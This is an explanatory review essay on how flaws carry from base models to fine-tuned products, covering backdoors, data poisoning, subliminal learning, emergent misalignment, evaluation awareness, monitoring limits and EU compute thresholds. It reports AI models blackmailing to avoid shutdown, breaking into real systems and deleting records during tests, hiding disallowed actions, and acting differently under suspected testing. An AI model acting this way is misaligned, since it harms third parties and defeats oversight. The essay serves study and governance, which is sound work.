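Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether stereotypes in a base model cause discrimination after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for two tasks. One was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they measured bias as a ratio:

bias = share of she/her biographies classified correctly / share of he/him biographies classified correctly

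A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. For surgeons it was about 0.77, meaning the classifier recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he". The other task was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the researchers counted how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people.

They then altered the base model before fine-tuning it. A debiasing method weakened the model's association between pronouns and occupations, but the gap for surgeons after fine-tuning stayed about the same however strongly they applied the method. Even a network with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (correlation 0.93).

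The fine-tuning data mattered more than the base model. When the share of she/her biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio was 6.5% higher. A change in the base model's association as large as the one the debiasing method made for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in the ratio. The base model had more influence in the toxicity task, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

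This does not mean that the classifiers inherited nothing. When Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of the groups from the toxicity data, the result depended on pretraining:

| | Fine-tuning data mention the groups | All mentions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Biased | Still biased, in much the same pattern |
| Model without pretraining | Biased | Original pattern gone |

The pretrained model could label the single word "gay" as toxic, apparently because it had learned from web text that people often use the word as an insult. Either source of data was enough to produce the bias, so cleaning only one achieved little. Skipping pretraining is impractical because it cut accuracy on this task from 94% to 67%. The study therefore shows that debiasing the base model is a poor fix on its own, but it doesn't rule out that bias transfers from the base model.

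*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found a more useful way to intervene early. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one task with a training objective that penalised bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without that objective. The resulting model was often less biased. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, since both studies show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

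Prompted models seem to inherit more bias than fine-tuned ones. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) reports that a model's gender bias correlates strongly with its bias when prompted to do a task, even if the prompt tells it to be fair. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that biases could transfer across several prompting strategies, tasks and demographic groups. This is expected, because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. For a chatbot or résumé screener that runs on prompts, these results are more relevant than experiments from 2022 with fine-tuned classifiers.

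### Planted flaws and contaminated data

Someone could also put a flaw into a model deliberately by contaminating the text it trains on. The most worrying kind stays hidden until a particular cue appears in the prompt, so ordinary tests do not reveal it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models with such flaws to study them. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to respond more precisely to the cue, which made the flaw harder to find.

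Hubinger's group planted these flaws after pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) contaminated a small part of the pretraining data instead, and three of the four kinds of flaw it tested still had measurable effects after post-training. The models it tested had at most 7 billion parameters. Together, the two studies are good evidence that later training cannot be relied on to remove such flaws.

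Contamination can also be accidental. The web contains many stories about AI systems that turn against people, and some researchers worry that models learn from these stories how an AI should behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this in March 2026 on a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to misbehave, another on 230,000 about AIs that behaved well, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, but no safety training.

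The three copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acted as an agent. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that the bad examples may have made alignment failures easier for the model to recognise.

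Hidden flaws probably last longer than a general tendency to misbehave because later training seldom includes the cue that triggers them, so gradient descent rarely corrects the model's response to it. A general tendency affects many answers, so later training has many more chances to correct it.

### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, which gives traits another route from one model to the next. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic design:

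1. A prompt gives the "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The resulting data never mention cats.
3. A "student" model trains on these numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes named cats, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reported that misalignment could pass between models in the same way. A filter for objectionable content would not help, because the numbers contain none.

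The effect was mostly absent when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers contain slight statistical traces of the teacher's parameters rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode. These traces affect a student that started from the same parameters.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters. In a simplified version, training moves the teacher's parameters by a small step, Δ_T, that lowers its loss on some task. On unrelated text, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each parameter. A student that starts from the same parameters has the same J. One step of gradient descent, with step size ε, to match the teacher's outputs moves the student by:

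Δ_S = ε JᵀJ Δ_T

The overlap between the two movements is:

Δ_T · Δ_S = ε |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher. The teacher's step lowered the loss on its task, so the student's step either lowers that loss too or leaves it unchanged. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a student that never sees the right answers to the teacher's task.

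Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and its output on the unrelated text is a + 2b. If the teacher raises a by 1 and b by 0.5, this output rises by 2. With a step size of 0.1, a student that copies the output raises a by 0.2 and b by 0.4. The overlap between the two changes is 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, which equals 0.1 × 2², so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction without any information about the teacher's task. If the student had a different base model, its Jacobian J would be different, so the overlap would no longer be a positive multiple of a square and could be negative.

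*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the argument guarantees only the student's first step near the shared starting point, whereas real training takes many steps. The overlap can also be close to zero, in which case the guarantee has little practical value. Nor does the argument cover the cat experiment, where the teacher got its trait from a prompt and training had not moved its parameters.

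Later experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested open-weight versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The student picked up the trait when the researchers used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters, together with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter. It did not pick up the trait when they trained all the parameters. Nor did it do so with plain gradient descent, the procedure in the mathematical argument, even when it learned the numbers about as well.

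OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether this explains the results with GPT-4o. The effect is real, but it may be uncommon in full-scale training. It also probably does not explain any habits that MiniMax's models picked up from Claude's answers, because MiniMax's models and Claude do not share a base model. Those answers could still pass on habits through their content and style.

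### Flaws that adaptation creates

Fine-tuning can also make a well-behaved model worse in ways that the fine-tuning data do not suggest. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, using "emergent" in a different sense from the one in the dispute over sudden jumps in capability.

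The misalignment rate depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain the change. The apparent intention behind the code also seemed to matter.

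In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

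Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. The model received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to copy, so Wang and colleagues infer that misalignment was easy to trigger because the model already had some representation of it. They looked for such a representation by comparing GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, and found ten patterns that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Strengthening the most effective one, a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

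These personas probably come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in open-weight models to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Nadaf extracted a persona pattern from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. However, the model had already been through post-training, which could have created the pattern. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

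*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the starting model matters. A model's internal values before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterward. Emergent misalignment is therefore partly inherited, because the fine-tuning brings out a character that the base model could already imitate.

How often this happens by accident is less clear. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, although fine-tuning on artificial conversations based on them did. Wang and colleagues also saw little effect from human-written data unless the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. When they trained models that cheated on real programming tasks, the models did not become broadly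 malicious, but they did deceive and undermine oversight more often. The difference between insecure code and security lessons did not appear in Nadaf's model, where the lessons produced at least as many misaligned answers as the code.

Misalignment caused by fine-tuning can be easy to repair. In Wang's tests, GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code showed no misalignment once it was fine-tuned on 200 harmless examples. The tests could miss misalignment that appears only after a cue.

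Further training can also weaken a model's existing safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that models complied with more harmful requests even after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data, though harmful data had a much larger effect. A safety test of the base model is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a fine-tuned version, which needs its own test.

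### Whether good behaviour carries over

Harmful lessons can spread far beyond their subject, and good ones might too. Anthropic needed good lessons to spread this way because its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the dilemmas required the model to act on its own with software tools. They think Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

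They compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Extra training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with the reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| A user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

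The advice data resembled the test least, but it was as effective as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate automated audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was critical. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

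In a more direct experiment on the base model, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had first been trained on.

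These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's, where documents about good AIs made little lasting difference. The two companies used different documents and different later training. Anthropic tested persistence with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which could strengthen the documents' effect, while OpenAI's training rewarded only reasoning tasks. A shortage of text cannot explain OpenAI's weaker result, since it used 340 million tokens and one of Anthropic's successful experiments with stories used only 14 million. Nobody has yet tested both sets of documents with both kinds of later training.

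Better training had not ended misbehaviour by late 2026. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had engaged in "notable instances of unwanted behavior", including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues had found that alignment training can fix the behaviour a test measures without improving much else. Training on dilemmas similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training.

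Such narrow training can hide a problem from the test designed to detect it. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude trained other models and improved their scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure. The higher scores are encouraging, but they do not show that the models will behave better in situations unlike the benchmarks.

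The table compares the evidence for each defect with the remedies that researchers have tried.

| Defect | Evidence of inheritance | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Strong for prompted models; mixed after fine-tuning, where the new data usually matter more | Careful fine-tuning data help; debiasing only the base model does little |
| Hidden planted flaw | Survived safety training in experiments | No reliable general remedy |
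| Bad examples of AI behaviour in training text | Lasted on similar questions but mostly faded elsewhere in OpenAI's test | Later reasoning training removed most of the effect |
| Trait passed through generated data | Found when teacher and student share a base model, but sensitive to the training method | Using a teacher with a different base model usually prevents it |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning triggers it, probably by strengthening personas already in the model | 200 harmless examples were enough for GPT-4o |
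| Misbehaviour where alignment training has gaps | Claude apparently fell back on patterns from pretraining | Varied training that explains the reasons for good behaviour; training on the test scenarios can hide the problem |

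## Assuring the safety of a model whose uses are not known in advance

A developer can test a base model before releasing it, but cannot test every product other people later make from it. In most engineering, safety work starts from a known use. The makers of a self-driving car, for example, specify the road layouts, speed limits and weather it can handle, and assess it under those conditions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. It uses "upstream safety" for work on what a model might do in any application, such as explaining how to make a bomb or evading human control. Upstream work has no list of conditions to start from, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a general-purpose model has no specification to verify it against.

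### How researchers first described the problem

Researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities attended a workshop on GPT-3 in October 2020. One participant said GPT-3's "capability surface" was so large that it was hard to list the model's uses, let alone make them all safe. GPT-3 accepts any text, so nobody could check every possible input in advance.

According to Tamkin and colleagues, the participants had the same difficulty with bias. Researchers usually measure bias in a particular use, so it was unclear how to change the training data of a model that has no single intended use. The participants discussed nine remedies, including content filters and wider testing, and considered none of them a complete solution. For example, a filter that blocks a slur can silence members of the targeted group who have reclaimed the word.

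Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that training datasets had become too large to document, so developers could not know which views and stereotypes their models had learned. They recommended collecting only as much text as a team could document thoroughly. Developers did not follow this advice, and they probably could not have built models of GPT-3's size if they had.

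Steinhardt's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), a response to the Stanford report on foundation models, argued that institutions would react too slowly to new abilities. He estimated that a new ability took six months to five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often took years or decades to respond to a new technology. Reliance on a few shared models would slow the response further, because their training data are hard to change. His main example of a risky ability was hacking.

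Ganguli and colleagues gave the fullest early account in 2022. They described large generative models by four features:

| Feature | Consequence |
|---|---|
| General performance improves smoothly with scale | Companies can expect a return on a larger model, so they build it |
| Specific abilities can appear abruptly | Tests of smaller models can miss them |
| Inputs are open-ended | An ability can stay unknown until somebody asks for it |
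| Outputs are open-ended | Developers cannot check every response, even to a single prompt |

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) argues that predictable progress encourages companies to build and release large pretrained models, although nobody can predict in detail what the models will do.

One example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Players found inputs that made the game produce text on any subject, which gave them access to nearly all of GPT-3's abilities through a product designed for one purpose.

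Ganguli and colleagues also tried using language models to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, a use they thought nobody should adopt. They gave the models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with some worked examples in the prompt. The table compares their largest model (52 billion parameters) with COMPAS, an algorithm designed for such predictions. A false positive is someone wrongly expected to reoffend, and a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates for Black and white defendants.

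| | Accuracy | False positive rate, Black defendants ÷ white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| Language model, race left out of the prompt | 63% | 1.5 |
| Language model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

The model was not built for this task, yet it was nearly as accurate as a specialised tool and about as biased. Neither was accurate enough to rely on. The experiment is good evidence that a general model can have a harmful use its developer never planned, but weaker evidence that such uses stay hidden, since the researchers found this one just by asking the model.

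### The combined argument

Together, these works support an argument with three premises:

1. When training ends, the developer does not know everything the model can do or is inclined to do.
2. Tests before release cover only some of the ways in which people will use the model.
3. A few models serve a very large number of uses.

A flaw or dangerous ability that the tests miss can therefore spread to many products before anyone finds it. The likelihood of this depends on how rare the problem is and how much testing the developer does.

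Suppose a model does something harmful in one use out of 100,000. A developer that runs 10,000 tests will probably never see it:

chance of no failure = (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

If a model behaves harmfully in about one of every 100,000 uses and customers use it a million times a day, it will behave harmfully about ten times a day. The developer would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, assuming the tests resemble real use. If the harm occurs only in a situation that no test includes, running more tests of the same kind will never reveal it.

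### Abilities that nobody has measured

Researchers can now forecast many abilities from smaller models, including some that had seemed to appear abruptly. This is one objection to the first premise, but such forecasts don't cover abilities that nobody has thought to test.

In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies deliberately test whether models can find such weaknesses, so they learned of this ability before release and could warn the US government. This counts in favour of testing, at least for abilities that someone has thought to look for.

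*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. Secrecy gives defenders time, but the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so withholding a model does not remove them, and another developer's model could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected encryption standards in the first half of 2027. If other developers are about six months behind, as open-weight models have been in cybersecurity, that leaves little time, and many organisations will take longer than these two companies to replace their encryption.

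Outsiders also have trouble judging the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the companies named no affected algorithm. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in one notice, while in a statement with two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat.

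### What tests before release can miss

Developers run two main kinds of safety test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network, and is often run with the model's safeguards switched off. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. Developers publish results from both in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model.

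In 2026, several models did serious harm during testing. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during capability evaluations. Each model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target and was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

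Anthropic's alignment evaluations had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise with conflicting signs about whether the surroundings were real and no solution within the permitted area. It has since built one, but only because this situation had already occurred. In the new test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

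The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own tests of Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that Mythos 5 often attacked people even in cases where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also breached Hugging Face during safety testing in July.

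These cases support the second premise, but the models had been instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents also show that a check just before release can come too late. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge during development.

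#### Models that suspect a test

An alignment evaluation is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and adapt its behaviour. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a UK government test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

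A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, checking inside the network for signs that the suspicion influenced a choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how much the behaviour changes or in which direction. Without that information, readers of the system card cannot tell how far to discount the results.

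Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of safety when a model suspects a test, though bad behaviour is still strong evidence against it. Mythos 5 kept asserting that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful actions as alignment failures even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

#### Thresholds and outside testers

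Developers also need a standard for deciding which test results show that a model is too dangerous. Anthropic had participants attempt difficult biology tasks with help from Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's next risk threshold, but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have reached it. Without a limit set in advance, a developer can keep accepting small increases in risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale and undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its assessment.

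Outside testers can correct for a developer's interests, since a company that finds a danger it cannot fix has to admit to releasing a dangerous product. But Axios reports that these testers are struggling to keep up with the pace of new models and the cost of computing. After its own incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk security tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. During the pause, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had skipped that step, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute depends on developers' cooperation because it is not seeking to impose requirements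 on them.

### Whether safety belongs to the model or the system

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that testers cannot establish a model's safety by examining the model alone. One of their examples is a phishing email, which may just tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The attachment does the damage, and the model that wrote the email has no access to it. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The best defences are outside the model, in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

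They make a similar point about biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask also come up in ordinary biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, where the content is harmful however it is used.

The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts many of these points but not the general rule. It argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so people have to decide case by case. The incidents of 2026 support this view. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test network, a protection outside the model, would have prevented all four of its incidents. But the research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, so a model's inclinations also matter. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote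 mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents.

Their objection does not weaken the second premise, because if safety depends on the context, testing the model alone covers even less of what matters. The objection instead supports giving more of the work to deployers, the organisations that build the model into a product or use it in their own operations.

#### Dividing the work

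Neither the developer of a model nor a hospital that deploys it has enough information to judge the whole system. The developer has the parameters and the training data, and can look for dangerous abilities or retrain the model. The hospital knows who its patients are, which records the model can read and who checks the answers.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests that deployers try to predict where a system will fail and avoid using it there, which is a more modest goal than verifying it everywhere. The paper describes several hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One has trouble mainly on winding roads, while another fails in no obvious pattern. The first car is the better choice because its passengers can avoid winding roads.

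This division works for a deployer who has a narrow task and can keep users to it. AI Dungeon had a narrow purpose, but its players could still use GPT-3's other capabilities. A deployer also needs to know what the developer found in its tests, and developers have been disclosing less. Fine-tuning complicates the division because the new version needs its own upstream tests, and whoever fine-tuned it may lack the original developer's expertise.

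### Monitoring and release

The third premise has an advantage, since one model is easier to monitor and repair than thousands. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Nobody could have run this search if a thousand organisations had each trained their own model.

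Monitoring how people use a model after release can also be easier than making it refuse the right requests. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account, and may already know of an attack that used the model's output, whereas the model has to judge each request as it arrives.

Monitoring has limits even at a company that fully controls its model. Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents, which took place in January 2026 and was discovered in August. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Developers often use one model to monitor another,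 which helps little if both make the same mistakes.

How much monitoring is possible depends on how the developer releases the model:

| Release | Control that the developer keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Can watch, change or stop the model | Outsiders may know nothing about its abilities |
| Selected customers | Can vet users and watch requests | Few people look for faults, and somebody has to choose who gets access |
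| Public access through an API | Can watch requests, block accounts and update the model | Harm can spread quickly before the developer notices |
| Staged release of weights, from small versions to large | Can stop before releasing the next version | Small versions may lack the ability that makes the largest one dangerous |
| Full open-weight release | None over copies that people have downloaded | Nobody can recall the model or make users install a correction |

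Participants in the 2020 workshop thought OpenAI could constrain GPT-3 more easily through an API than by releasing it openly. They did not settle who should get access, or how a large community could search for misuse through an interface OpenAI controlled. Those questions remain open, though developers now offer different levels of access to the same model. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

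The case for restricting a model depends on its marginal risk, the danger its release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate images. The cybersecurity finding concerned much weaker models than those of 2026, so it is no longer a good guide. Marginal risk can also fall once a similar model is available to everyone, so the second developer to release a model with a dangerous ability has less reason to hold back than the first.

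### The European Union's AI Act

Governments have to decide which models to regulate before they know what people will use them for. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally assigned duties by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, so lawmakers added separate rules for the models themselves.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. It mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as typical but does not require it. This definition is close to Stanford's definition of a foundation model but puts more weight on what the model can do. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which makes it less clear how the Act applies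 to incidents in early testing, like those of 2026.

All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, though many open-source models are exempt from these two duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act describes partly as risk that can spread "at scale across the value chain". This description is close to the conclusion of the combined argument. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

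Training compute determines much of this in practice:

| Training compute | Source of the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 operations, and able to generate text, speech, images or video | European Commission guidelines, 2025 | Suggests that the model is general-purpose |
| More than 10^25 operations | AI Act | The model presumably has systemic risk |
| More than 10^26 operations | California's 2025 law | The model counts as a frontier model |
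| More than a third of the original model's compute, spent on modifying it | European Commission guidelines, 2025 | The company that modified it takes on a provider's duties for the modification |

GPT-3, with 3.15 × 10^23 operations, would pass the lowest threshold but is about 32 times below the one for systemic risk.

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, based on evidence such as its abilities and number of users.

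The one-third rule gives companies that modify models some certainty about whether they count as providers, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 short programming examples, which took a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it originally. Under the guideline, a company that did this by accident would not become the provider of a new general-purpose model.

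### Why efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold

Compute is useful as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and it does not depend on how the model behaves when tested. It also lets developers of small models know that they are exempt. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless thought that policymakers had chosen 10^26 rather arbitrarily, for lack of any meaningful basis for a number.

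The larger problem is that a fixed amount of compute buys more ability each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g per year, a level of ability that takes C₀ operations today will take this many after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The table applies this to a model that needed exactly 10^25 operations in 2024, using two of the published estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Year | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
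|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |

By 2026, a developer could reach the same ability with about a ninth of the threshold at the slower rate of progress, or a thirty-sixth at the faster rate. At the faster rate, such a model would fall below the guideline for being general-purpose by 2028. These figures are extrapolations, and progress may slow, but the amount needed is clearly falling.

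A compute threshold can still work if lawmakers mainly want to cover the leading developers, because those companies keep using more compute. Even for this purpose it is becoming less reliable, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's threshold. The EU's threshold is lower, so models are less likely to fall below it. The EU also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data before release, but neither threshold counts the compute a reasoning model uses to answer.

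The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as algorithms improve. To follow the sixfold rate, the Commission would have had to lower the threshold to 2.8 × 10^23 operations by 2026. The stricter duties would then apply even to GPT-3, because a threshold low enough to cover efficient new models also covers weak old ones. Lawmakers could use measured abilities instead, and the Commission's power to designate individual models is a step toward this. But they would then depend on safety tests, and it is hard to choose what to test, and models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.
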